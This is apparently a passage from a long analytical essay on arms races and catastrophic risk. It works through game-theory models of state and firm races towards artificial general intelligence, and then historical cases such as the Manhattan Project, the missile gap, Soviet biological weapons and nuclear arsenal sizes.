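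The state would switch to the powerful version as soon as that version's risk fell below 18%. From then until further research brought the risk down to 3%, a disaster would be more likely than it was at the start. If researchers got the risk down to 2%, the state would face a risk only one percentage point lower than at the start, even though the powerful version had become safer by 18 percentage points.

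Enmity changes the effect of the same research:

| Enmity | Risk the state runs before the research | Risk after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 8% |

When enmity is low, the state doesn't want the powerful version even at 8% risk. When enmity is high, the state was already using that version at 20%, so the research helps. Bitter rivals are more dangerous overall, but safety research is also most likely to reduce the danger in their case.

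Switching to the powerful version serves the interests of the state with an enmity of 0.5. But it more than doubles the risk to a neutral neighbour, which gains nothing from a victory. If the rival switches too, neither side keeps the better chance of winning, and both face the extra risk.

This doesn't make safety research a bad idea in general. Risk compensation matters when fear of a disaster keeps a dangerous version of a technology out of use. If a law or a high price keeps it out of use, making it safer won't change that. Researchers who suspect that fear is the reason could finish their work before sharing it, or work on the safer version instead, so that states have less reason to abandon it.

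### Luck and knowledge of the rival

When Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the basic model, a state whose score is *g* higher than its rival's wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*mg*)),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1, 77% when *m* is 6 and more than 99% when *m* is 30. Decisiveness is probably low in early research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when the remaining work is mostly engineering.

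Luck makes the biggest difference to rivals who know they are close. Two states that know they are equal choose a safety level of 2/(*me*), up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is enmity and a lower *m* means that luck matters more. At an enmity of 0.9, this level is 0.07 when *m* is 30 and 0.37 when *m* is 6. When *m* is 1, they take complete precautions. Cutting safety is tempting only if it greatly improves a state's chance of winning, which it doesn't when the outcome depends mostly on luck.

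A state that doesn't know its rival's strength has to average over rivals of every strength. A small cut in safety makes no difference against most of them, and a little luck hardly changes the average. So as decisiveness falls, caution rises faster among close rivals with public information than among states with private information. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities spread between 0 and 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous when decisiveness (*m*) is above about 6, and private information is more dangerous below that.

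In the basic model, which leaves out luck, both risks are about 49% at this simulation's settings, so adding luck must be what makes public information worse here. It does so because the laggard, which takes fewer precautions, now sometimes wins. When *m* is 20 and enmity is 0.9, a leader that is 0.51 ahead chooses a safety level of about 0.51 and wins 90% of the time. The laggard chooses about 0.11 and wins the other 10%. Without luck, the leader would always win, with a safety level of 0.57.

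The two models agree more than they first seem to. Public information reduces the pressure to race when rivals are far apart in capability and makes them reckless when they are close, and decisiveness determines which effect is larger. The basic model's finding in favour of total ignorance still holds when luck is included, but it has little practical use because a government usually has some idea of what it can build.

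States act on how decisive they believe a lead would be, and they may be wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can increase the risk by persuading governments that every small lead counts.

Their historical evidence is suggestive at best. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb could be built soon, and the United States was spending far more on the project. That fits a rise in decisiveness, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have hurried its government anyway.

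The cases on information have a similar weakness. The Americans learned how close the race was when the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, and they sped up their own programme. South Africa had secretly assembled a nuclear weapon by 1979, and no race followed. But none of its neighbours was close to having a bomb, so secrecy may not be the reason no race followed.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider the case where the loser's precautions matter too, since a losing state may run dangerous tests before the race ends. If both states' precautions count equally, a state's care partly benefits its rival whenever the rival wins, so each state has less reason to be careful. With no information about capabilities and an enmity of 0.9, their safety level falls by 45%, unless they were already taking more care than they needed.

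States in this model can also differ in how much they mind a disaster. A state that minds less takes fewer precautions, and the other side cuts its precautions in response.

### Preemption when everyone shares the disaster

The bleak result of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, that players race however large the shared disaster would be, takes only a few lines to derive. In the simplest case, two states are about to finish an artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability *π*, the system is safe and the state wins a prize worth *V*. Otherwise, there is a disaster that costs each state *D*. The other state gets no prize but suffers the same disaster. The expected payoffs are

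deploying first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

letting the rival deploy: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The disaster term is the same in both, so deploying first is better by *πV* − *I*, whatever the value of *D*.

With a prize of 20, a cost of 10 and an 80% chance that the system is safe, the payoffs are:

| | Disaster costs 100 | Disaster costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −14 | −194 |
| Let the rival deploy | −20 | −200 |
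| Nobody deploys | 0 | 0 |

Deploying first is 6 points better than following in both columns. The state expects to lose by deploying, but it deploys anyway because it expects to lose more if the rival goes first. The paper calls the range of prizes where this happens the "suicide region". If the disaster means a loss of 100, the region runs from 12.5, where deploying first starts to beat following, to 37.5, where deployment starts to be worth its risks. If the loss is 1,000, the lower end stays at 12.5 but the upper end rises to 262.5.

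*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* therefore predicts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that shows everyone how bad a larger one would be, won't slow the race unless it leads to new rules. That prediction is too strong even under the paper's own formula. The size of the disaster cancels out, but its probability also affects the chance of getting the prize. If a warning convinced both states that the system had only a 40% chance of being safe, the prize would be worth 8 points on average, less than the cost of 10, so each would rather leave deployment to the other.

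Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms may race towards artificial general intelligence even when its expected value to them is negative, but only above a critical market size. Below that size, firms expect to gain from reaching it. Extra resources for each firm reduce the risk of catastrophe in smaller markets but increase it above the critical size. The paper's abstract lists consolidation, limits on resources and the entry of a cautious public developer among the policies that can help in some circumstances.

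### Where the size of the disaster matters again

The main objection, shown in the bottom row of the table, is that the disaster cancels out only if somebody is certain to deploy. Let *p* be the probability that the rival deploys if the state holds back. When the disaster is a loss of 100, the state's expected loss is 20*p* if it holds back and 14 if it deploys, so it deploys only if it thinks *p* is above 70%. When the disaster is a loss of 1,000, that threshold rises to 97%. A worse disaster therefore deters the state unless it is almost certain that its rival will deploy.

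The paper accepts this for a nuclear standoff, where a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. It argues that the race to artificial general intelligence is different because it is already under way, and a state should assume its rival is accelerating. But a rival still doing research has not yet deployed anything, and the state needs to be almost certain about deployment.

Inside the suicide region, the two states are in an assurance game. Each prefers mutual restraint (worth 0) to deploying alone (worth −14), but would rather deploy than be left behind. If the prize rises to 50 while the loss from a disaster stays at 100, deploying alone is worth +10 and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A worse disaster can turn it back into an assurance game. As the size of the disaster grows, the suicide region widens, and so does the range of prizes over which trust would be enough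 to prevent deployment.

RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a compatible result, that cooperation can be stable when the harm from an AI acting against its makers' intentions exceeds the advantage of moving first. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, likewise treat a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a "trust dilemma". They argue that an American race assumes the technology would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first, and that these same assumptions imply racing is extremely dangerous. In their view, it would raise the risks of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI, and of undermining liberal democracy.

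The size of the disaster also affects the decision to deploy first if one side's system is safer. Say that State A's system has an 80% chance of being safe and State B's has a 70% chance. If a disaster means a loss of 100 for each state, A gets −14 by deploying first and −30 by letting B do it. If the loss is 1,000, A gets −194 or −300, so a worse disaster gives the safer state more reason to hurry. B, with a loss of 100, gets −26 by deploying first and −20 by letting A do it, and its reason to wait also grows with the disaster. This would work out well if the two states agreed on whose system was safer. If each believes its own is, fear of disaster makes both hurry, which *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls the "saviour's trap".

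Extra time spent on safety can have the same effect as a difference in skill. In the calculation, a rival allowed to go first deploys immediately, with a system no safer than the state's own. If the rival would spend another year on safety and reach 90%, the state's expected score from letting it go first would be −10, which is better than −14.

Commitments can also make states take the disaster into account again. In the assurance game, a believable promise is enough. When the prize is 50, however, a state gains 10 points by breaking its promise, so the agreement needs a penalty. If the deploying state alone had to pay a fine of 60 after a disaster, its payoff would fall by 12 points on average, which is more than it would gain. Nobody could collect the fine after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts, so the paper proposes that developers deposit money beforehand and lose it if they deploy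 without a safety certificate. But according to the paper, no company or state could deposit enough to cover global ruin.

States may also be able to keep a bargain without an outside enforcer. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each has a reason to comply because the other would stop keeping its side if it didn't. When the rewards for being first are high, though, the bargain can prevent a race only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard.

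Monitoring can help make promises believable, but it can also increase the danger near the end of a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that reliable monitoring will calm both sides while neither can deploy soon. If monitoring later showed a laggard that its rival was about to finish, the laggard might rush to deploy an unsafe system. Emery-Xu and colleagues find something similar about public information.

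### The conditions side by side

The table shows whether each change raises or lowers the risk. The entries on a worse disaster include the cases worked out above, where the rival might hold back.

| Change | Raises the risk when | Lowers the risk when | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laggard catches up | Enmity is moderate, or the laggard was too weak to gamble | Enmity is high and the laggard was strong enough to gamble | *Safety Not Guaranteed* |
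| The riskiest version becomes safer | States adopt it while it is still riskier than the version they were using | States were already using it, or it becomes safer than the version it replaces | *Safety Not Guaranteed* |
| Rivals learn each other's strength | Enmity is high and small leads decide the race | Luck plays a large part | Emery-Xu and colleagues |
| Small leads become more decisive | In most cases | Rarely, and only slightly, when capabilities are public and luck already matters little | Emery-Xu and colleagues |
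| Enmity rises | Losing becomes bad enough to justify cutting safety | Never | Emery-Xu and colleagues |
| A disaster would be worse | Each side thinks it is the safer one and expects the other to deploy | The rival might hold back | *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* |
| Each firm gets more resources | The market is above the critical size | The market is below it | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues |

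## How fear and secrecy start races and keep them going

The models assume that the rivals are really racing. Governments often can't tell whether a rival is racing, because it hides its work. A mistaken belief about the other side can start a race and keep it going for years.

### The German bomb

After German chemists split uranium in Berlin in December 1938, physicists who had fled to the United States feared that Germany would turn the discovery into a weapon. According to the Nuclear Museum, many people thought Germany might be as much as two years ahead. They had almost no information about German work, but they knew that Germany had Werner Heisenberg and other excellent physicists, and assumed that these physicists would see the same possibilities they did.

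In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the American project's Chicago laboratory, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, he would expect them to be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the Americans planned to have any. Compton had no access to intelligence on the German programme. He also wanted to speed up the American one, and the warning helped his case, though he seems to have believed it.

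The Germans saw the same possibilities, but they thought a bomb would be too hard to build during the war. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, they had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, and they never organised an industrial effort like the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. The Americans were moving from research to production that same year, and from then on they were racing a competitor that had more or less dropped out.

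Better intelligence was slow to change minds. By the end of 1943, British intelligence officers had concluded that the German work was making no real progress. They could follow Heisenberg's movements easily, and they saw no sign of the factories a bomb would require. General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that Germany was unlikely to use an atomic weapon. But he wouldn't accept the conclusion as final until someone had explained away repeated reports that Germany had enough raw material.

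In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific leader of a mission that followed the Allied armies into Europe, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. His team had inspected laboratories, read documents, questioned scientists and tested river water for radioactivity. Groves apparently kept some doubts until Allied troops seized the German scientists and materials in the spring of 1945.

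Groves reasonably argued that wrongly assuming there was a German bomb would waste money, while wrongly assuming there wasn't might lose the Allies London. But this argument provides no stopping point, because no amount of searching can prove that nothing is hidden. It also doesn't explain why work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at the Los Alamos laboratory, was the only scientist there who left because Germany was out of the race. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), which the Nuclear Museum excerpts as *Rotblat Account*, he recalled Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat couldn't vouch for the exact words, but he was sure of the meaning. The remark shocked him because thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany. He kept working for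 some months because, as the biography *Joseph Rotblat* quotes him, the Germans might still "find a shortcut". Late in 1944 he learned that they had abandoned their project, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Other scientists gave Rotblat several reasons for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether their calculations would prove correct. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat believed that the scientists who gave these reasons were a minority, and that most were content to let others decide how to use their work. Once he had decided to leave, he couldn't argue with them because the head of intelligence at Los Alamos insisted that he tell nobody his reason. The agreed story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

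Fear of Germany explains why the Manhattan Project started, and why it accelerated in 1942, much better than it explains why the Americans finished the bomb. The war with Japan gave them a strong reason to finish, but Japan wasn't a serious competitor in building a bomb. By the end, the project had a large staff, enormous factories and a nearly finished weapon, and people found other reasons to complete it.

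### Checking whether a bomb could ignite the air

In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested at a secret meeting in Berkeley that a nuclear explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere or the hydrogen in the oceans. The explosion would heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, the fusion would heat the surrounding air, and the reaction would spread across the planet.

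This can happen only if fusion adds energy to the hot air faster than radiation carries it away. Hans Bethe, another physicist at the meeting, soon found problems with Teller's calculation, and the group went on working. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the fuller argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946). They found that energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature, even if nitrogen reacted far more readily than anyone expected. At extreme temperatures, losses were only about 1.6 times gains, but only bombs much larger than those then under consideration could produce such temperatures. They still recommended further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

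The journalist and novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton and reported in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had been more than about three in a million. It's unclear where that number came from, since the 1946 report gives no probability. On the eve of the first test, Trinity, Enrico Fermi jokingly offered to take bets on whether the atmosphere would ignite.

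*Safety Not Guaranteed* uses this episode as an example of rivalry leading people to take a terrible risk, and gives fear of a German bomb as part of the reason. That fear helps explain the decision to build the weapon, but not the test, which took place on 16 July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered. The most immediate pressure on the schedule was diplomatic, because President Truman wanted a result for the Potsdam conference with Stalin and Churchill, which opened the next day.

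The physicists took the danger seriously enough to calculate it, and their calculation was right. But secrecy removed an outside check. Everyone who judged whether the test was safe belonged to the project that wanted to carry it out, and the other people who would have died in a disaster had no say. The physicists' successors got another calculation wrong. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, exploded with a force of about 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing.

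### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Within weeks it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans concluded that their country was falling behind, and the supposed "missile gap" became an issue in the 1960 presidential election.

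The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) admits that American intelligence "grossly overestimated" Soviet prospects. Parkinson and Potter, in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a history written for the CIA, compare some of the forecasts with the number of launchers that analysts later established:

| Date of estimate | Soviet force predicted | Predicted for | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 missiles | Between mid-1960 and mid-1961 | 4 |
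| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers | Mid-1961 | 4 |
| August 1960 | 200, 400 or 700 launchers | Mid-1963 | 91 |
| September 1961 | 75–125 launchers | Mid-1963 | 91 |

The August 1960 row has three numbers because the agencies couldn't agree. In *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, which the State Department later published, the Army and Navy favoured 200, the head of the CIA 400 and the Air Force 700. None of them could identify any operational launch site apart from the test range.

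With so little direct evidence, analysts reasoned from what the Soviet Union could build and what its generals would sensibly want. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, wrote in early 1961 that he would have preferred to give no numbers but thought the threat was too important to leave them out. The analysts also expected the Soviet Union to deploy large numbers of the missile it was testing, but Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better design. The missile was good for launching satellites but was a poor weapon, because it was huge and couldn't be kept fueled for long.

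The analysts gave too little weight to finding nothing. According to the CIA, they held that an absence of firm evidence of deployment couldn't be taken to mean an absence of deployment. That is correct as logic but incomplete as a way of estimating. Suppose an analyst is 60% sure that the Soviet programme is large. A search would miss a large programme half the time and a small one nine times in ten. If it finds nothing, the probability of a large programme should fall to

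(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 45%.

A second empty search, in different places, should reduce it to about 32%. Army intelligence officers made essentially this objection in 1960, warning that dismissing the negative evidence led to "unrealistic over-estimation". The CIA's Roland Inlow also had doubts, because American experience suggested that a Soviet force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen any sign of them.

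Secrecy on both sides made the mistake harder to correct. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, hid how few missiles he had, and CIA analysts believed him when he boasted in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing them. US Air Force intelligence kept a long list of suspected launch sites largely to itself until a joint committee demanded it. The committee's working group checked about 95 places and could confirm only the known test range. The American estimates were secret too, so the public heard selected conclusions from politicians and officials who used them to argue about the defence budget.

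Some organisations benefited when the Soviet threat looked large. Parkinson and Potter counted 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate and say these supported the military services' short-term interests. A larger Soviet force would threaten American bomber bases sooner, which was a good argument for buying more Air Force missiles. In WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara recalled realising only later that the Air Force and the CIA had been working from different estimates. But self-interest can't explain the whole error. The CIA had no stake in missile purchases, yet its estimate was still far too high, and the most accurate estimates came from the Army and Navy, which also had budgets to defend.

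The correction came mostly from new sources of information. American satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in August 1960, and in 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for the West, described the missile gap as a hoax. In September 1961 *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The Air Force still dissented, estimating about 50.

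By the middle of 1961 the United States had 42 ICBMs, 80 missiles on submarines and 1,720 bombers. Roswell Gilpatric, who was deputy defence secretary at the time, told the broadcaster WGBH years later that he and his colleagues had realised by February or March that the missile gap was in America's favour. He made the American lead public in a speech that October. Historians often cite this exposure of Soviet weakness as one of Khrushchev's reasons for putting missiles in Cuba the following year.

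The Soviet threat was real, however. The September estimate also included 250 to 300 Soviet launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of America's allies in Europe. American analysts had been roughly right about these launchers.

### Building after the correction

The discovery that the Soviet Union had hardly any ICBMs didn't end the American build-up. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, written in 1961 after estimates of the Soviet force had fallen, Robert McNamara recommended 1,887 ICBMs and submarine missiles by mid-1967. He rejected the services' plan for 3,569 because it would cost about 10 billion dollars more over five years and destroy very few extra targets. He also opposed building a force that could disarm the Soviet Union in a surprise attack, partly because that might provoke an arms race.

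McNamara still worried about being outnumbered. A much larger Soviet force could destroy American missiles even in protected silos, and he thought it might make Soviet leaders more aggressive. Nobody knew how many missiles the Soviets would build, since they might not have decided yet and American actions would influence them. That was a reason against his plan, because if Soviet leaders were still deciding, a large American build-up could persuade them to match it.

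By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs and 656 missile launchers on submarines. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967), McNamara defended preparing for "a worst plausible case". But he said that with more accurate information about Soviet plans, the United States wouldn't have needed such a large arsenal.

But states don't always overestimate their rivals. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared American forecasts with what the Soviet Union actually built, and found that those made in the 1960s were usually too low. The Soviet Union caught up with the American ICBM force by about 1970. Its leaders may have been responding to the American build-up, or they may have always wanted a large force and taken longer than expected to build it, and the missile counts are consistent with both explanations.

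### Soviet biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning such weapons, then secretly expanded its own programme. Part of the work took place in Biopreparat, which the government created in the early 1970s and passed off as a civilian pharmaceutical business. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, defected in 1992 and described the programme in *Biohazard* (1999). He estimated that the programme employed about 60,000 people at its height, roughly half of them in Biopreparat, and worked on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox.

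According to Alibek, he and his colleagues believed that the Americans had hidden their programme rather than closed it. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he visited American sites with a Soviet delegation and found the old weapons facilities derelict or converted to other uses. The United States may have encouraged the original belief. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, argued in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that American agencies had fed Soviet intelligence false reports of a secret biological programme. If Garthoff is right, the deception helped to justify the kind of work that the convention was supposed to end.

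Fear probably wasn't the only reason for the Soviet biological weapons programme. Soviet biology had fallen badly behind after the state suppressed genetics for decades, and Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering had military uses. The weapons programme then paid for modern laboratories. The belief that the United States was cheating suited scientists who wanted funding, and secrecy kept most people who might have questioned that belief from knowing the programme existed. The programme looks like a good example of the secretive bureaucracies that Founders Pledge expects great-power competition to produce.

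In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The laboratory belonged to the defence ministry, not Biopreparat. Alibek heard that workers had removed a clogged filter and that nobody replaced it before the next shift restarted the machinery. The wind carried the spores over the southern part of the city, and doctors at first didn't know what was killing their patients.

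Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The KGB took hospital records, but two pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, kept tissue samples and notes from the autopsies. In 1988 Soviet officials presented the meat story in the United States, reporting 96 cases and 64 deaths, and some American scientists found it plausible. In 1992 Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible.

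Matthew Meselson and colleagues investigated on site and published their findings in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994). They identified 77 patients, of whom at least 66 had died. They mapped where the victims had been in early April and found that most had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running downwind from the laboratory. Animals died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away, a pattern that bad meat would not explain. The team estimated that the release weighed less than a gram. Alibek puts the death toll at more than 100, but the secrecy makes that figure hard to check.

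Fear of an American programme kept the Soviet one going. American officials suspected early that the Soviet Union had an offensive biological weapons programme and accused it publicly in 1980, but the United States didn't restart its own. Nixon's advisers had thought that biological weapons added little for a country that already had nuclear ones, and that judgement still held whether or not the Soviets were cheating.

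### When firmness helps and when it backfires

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained how the security dilemma can escalate. A state that arms because it feels insecure knows its own intentions are peaceful and assumes its neighbour knows this too. When the neighbour arms in response, the state concludes that the neighbour is preparing for aggression and buys more weapons. Jervis called this the spiral model. It adds a psychological mistake to the security dilemma, since each state underestimates how frightening it looks.

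Worst-case planning can produce the same result without the mistake. Even in an assurance game, a government that always prepares for the most dangerous choice its rival is likely to make acts as if the rival will almost certainly race. So it races, and its preparations give the rival a reason to race too.

Jervis contrasted this with the deterrence model, in which one state really does want to expand and treats concessions as a sign of weakness. The right response is then to be firm and well armed. The usual example is Germany in the 1930s, when Britain and France rearmed too slowly and their concessions encouraged Hitler to demand more. The two models recommend opposite policies, so a government that uses the wrong one can make things worse, either by tempting an aggressor with reassurance or by making a frightened state dangerous with threats.

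RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), also by Wohlstetter, argues strongly that countries have to prepare against some rivals. It questioned the common assumption that a general nuclear war was extremely unlikely. Wohlstetter argued that nuclear weapons deter an attack only if enough of them can survive it, and that this takes continual effort and money. The missile gap doesn't refute his argument, because bombers parked at a few unprotected bases were vulnerable even though most of the Soviet missiles that could have destroyed them didn't exist yet.

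His argument supports building some weapons more than others. Missiles hidden in submarines can survive an attack without threatening the other side's ability to retaliate, but a large number of accurate missiles aimed at its silos would threaten that ability. McNamara's plan included both protected forces and enough weapons to attack Soviet bases and missile sites. Soviet planners had no good way to tell whether he intended those weapons for a response, as he said, or for a first strike.

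Jervis didn't think either model was right in general. A government has to work out what its rival wants, and it can't tell from the rival's weapons, because an aggressor and a frightened defender may buy the same ones. The rival's response to a limited concession can be more informative. A frightened state is likely to relax a little, while an aggressor is more likely to ask for something else. This test is imperfect, since a patient aggressor could pretend to relax, but it is less harmful than a wrong guess.

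### Do arms races lead to war?

Michael Wallace tried to answer this statistically in *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979). He took 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965 and checked whether the two sides' military spending had been growing unusually fast together beforehand. The results were striking:

| | Disputes | Ended in war | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race beforehand | 28 | 23 | 82% |
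| No arms race beforehand | 71 | 3 | 4% |

Critics soon found problems. Erich Weede, in *Arms Races and Escalation: Some Persisting Doubts* (1980), pointed out that Wallace counted each pair of countries separately, so the two world wars supplied many of his 23 cases. Britain, France and Russia each fought Germany in 1914, but these weren't independent tests of whether arms races cause wars. Wallace also measured races by multiplying the two sides' rates of growth in spending, so a very fast build-up by one country could count as a race even if the other's was much slower.

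In *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look* (1983), Paul Diehl combined related disputes and counted a build-up as mutual only if both sides were arming quickly. Only 3 of the 12 disputes that followed a mutual build-up ended in war, and 10 of the 13 wars in his data had no such build-up before them. So most of the effect Wallace found had depended on how he counted wars and defined an arms race.

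Later studies supported part of Wallace's finding. Susan Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) compared the competing measures and found that build-ups did make escalation more likely, but mainly before nuclear weapons. Wallace had looked only at disputes that had already happened, so his data would have missed any arms race that frightened both sides into avoiding disputes. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005), by Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison, instead identified arms races between long-term rivals whether or not a dispute followed, and found that the races were associated with more disputes and more wars.

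The hardest problem in testing whether arms races cause war is that hostile states are more likely both to arm and to fight. Suppose there are 100 hostile pairs of countries and 100 friendly ones, and that weapons have no effect on whether they go to war. Sixty of the hostile pairs and ten of the friendly pairs have arms races. Whether or not they race, 30% of hostile pairs and 2% of friendly pairs go to war. Then 26% of the racing pairs would go to war, compared with 11% of the others. A researcher who couldn't measure hostility would conclude that arms races more than double the risk of war.

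Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl tried to separate the effect of arms races from that of existing hostility in *Just Part of the Game?* (2011). They found that arms races were more common between established rivals, and that the link between races and war held within rivalries rather than for states in general. This claim is weaker than Wallace's but harder to dismiss, because comparing rivals with other rivals removes some of the difference in hostility. A pair that is about to fight may still be more hostile than other rivals in ways that no dataset records.

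In nearly all the wars in these studies, at least one side had no nuclear weapons, which makes the findings hard to apply to catastrophic risk. The United States and the Soviet Union had the largest arms race in history and never fought each other directly. Deterrence may have kept them from fighting, or they may have been lucky, and we can't tell which from a single case.

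## How institutions shape hazard, vulnerability and exposure: the case of nuclear forces

Deterrence and luck are hard to tell apart partly because both worked through the same organisations. A warhead in a locked bunker harms nobody. The orders, equipment and habits of the people who look after it affect how likely it is to explode and who would be nearby, and fear of a rival can change all of these.

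### Dangers that people make or keep

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, classify vulnerabilities and exposures by how people come to have them. (They published a first version in 2018.) Ontological ones come with being human on this planet. Passive vulnerabilities exist because nobody has acted, active ones because somebody acted carelessly, and intentional ones because somebody wanted them or knowingly kept them. Lawyers would speak of omission, negligence and intention. The types of exposure are similar:

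| Type | Vulnerability | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | Dependence on food, water and air | Living on a planet with supervolcanoes |
| Passive (for exposure, indirect) | No effective global body for managing crises | Synthetic biology and AI, which people develop for other purposes |
| Active (for exposure, direct) | Power grids that a solar flare could disable | War, deforestation |
| Intentional | Missiles ready to launch on a warning that may be false | Nuclear and biological weapons that states keep for deterrence |

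Liu and colleagues further divide passive and active vulnerabilities into built, institutional and cultural ones. The power grid is a built vulnerability. A bureaucracy whose narrow interests block cooperation on a known danger is an institutional one, and a public that laughs at disaster scenarios is a cultural one.

Rivalry appears in several of these categories. Competition pushes organisations towards whatever works best in normal times, such as growing the same few crops everywhere, so one engineered disease could ruin harvests around the world. An intelligence service that finds a flaw in power station software may keep it secret to use against a rival, which leaves its own country's power stations open to the same attack.

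The categories overlap. Liu and colleagues list the existence of nuclear weapons as an intentional exposure, though most people would call it a hazard, because they use "exposure" for whatever brings a hazard and a vulnerability together. They write risk as hazard times vulnerability times exposure but note that this isn't a valid equation, so the classification works better as a checklist than as a measurement. Its most useful category for studying arms races is the intentional one, which covers people who see a danger and accept it for the sake of something else. After Hurricane Katrina, the American government spent billions rebuilding New Orleans, knowing that the city would still be unsafe, because people had other reasons for living there. A government that keeps missiles ready to launch similarly accepts a known danger for another purpose.

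In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) argue that many hazards and vulnerabilities arise within the global system of trade, politics and technology. Firms and states that gain from an activity tend to keep doing it, even if it makes the whole system more dangerous. This doesn't excuse the individual actors, and they point out that only nine states have nuclear weapons.

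The article also uses the concepts of amplification and latent risk. Amplification occurs when a system turns a limited shock into a much larger disaster. For example, a nuclear war could cool the planet and cause famine in countries that no bomb had hit. A latent risk stays dormant until conditions change.

Arnscheidt and colleagues suspect that vulnerability is growing because the world has become more connected, less varied and more dependent on technology that no one person fully understands. They borrow a thought experiment about a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. If the ladders are tied together, each is less likely to fall, but if one falls, they all do. The claim is hard to test because such a system has few small accidents before a large one.

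### Hazard: the size of the arsenals

The world's nuclear arsenals peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated) estimates that nine countries had 12,187 at the start of 2026. Most of this 83% fall happened in the 1990s, as the Cold War ended.

The timing of the cuts is good evidence that rivalry had kept the arsenals large. If the two governments had wanted tens of thousands of warheads for some other reason, such as jobs in weapons factories, the end of the hostility would have mattered less. Russia's economic collapse would probably have forced cuts there anyway, but it doesn't explain the American cuts.

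The world total of nuclear warheads is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling already-retired warheads. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) counts about 9,745 warheads in military stockpiles, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. China's arsenal, at around 620 warheads, is the fastest-growing, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Some Americans want to deploy more warheads in response. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

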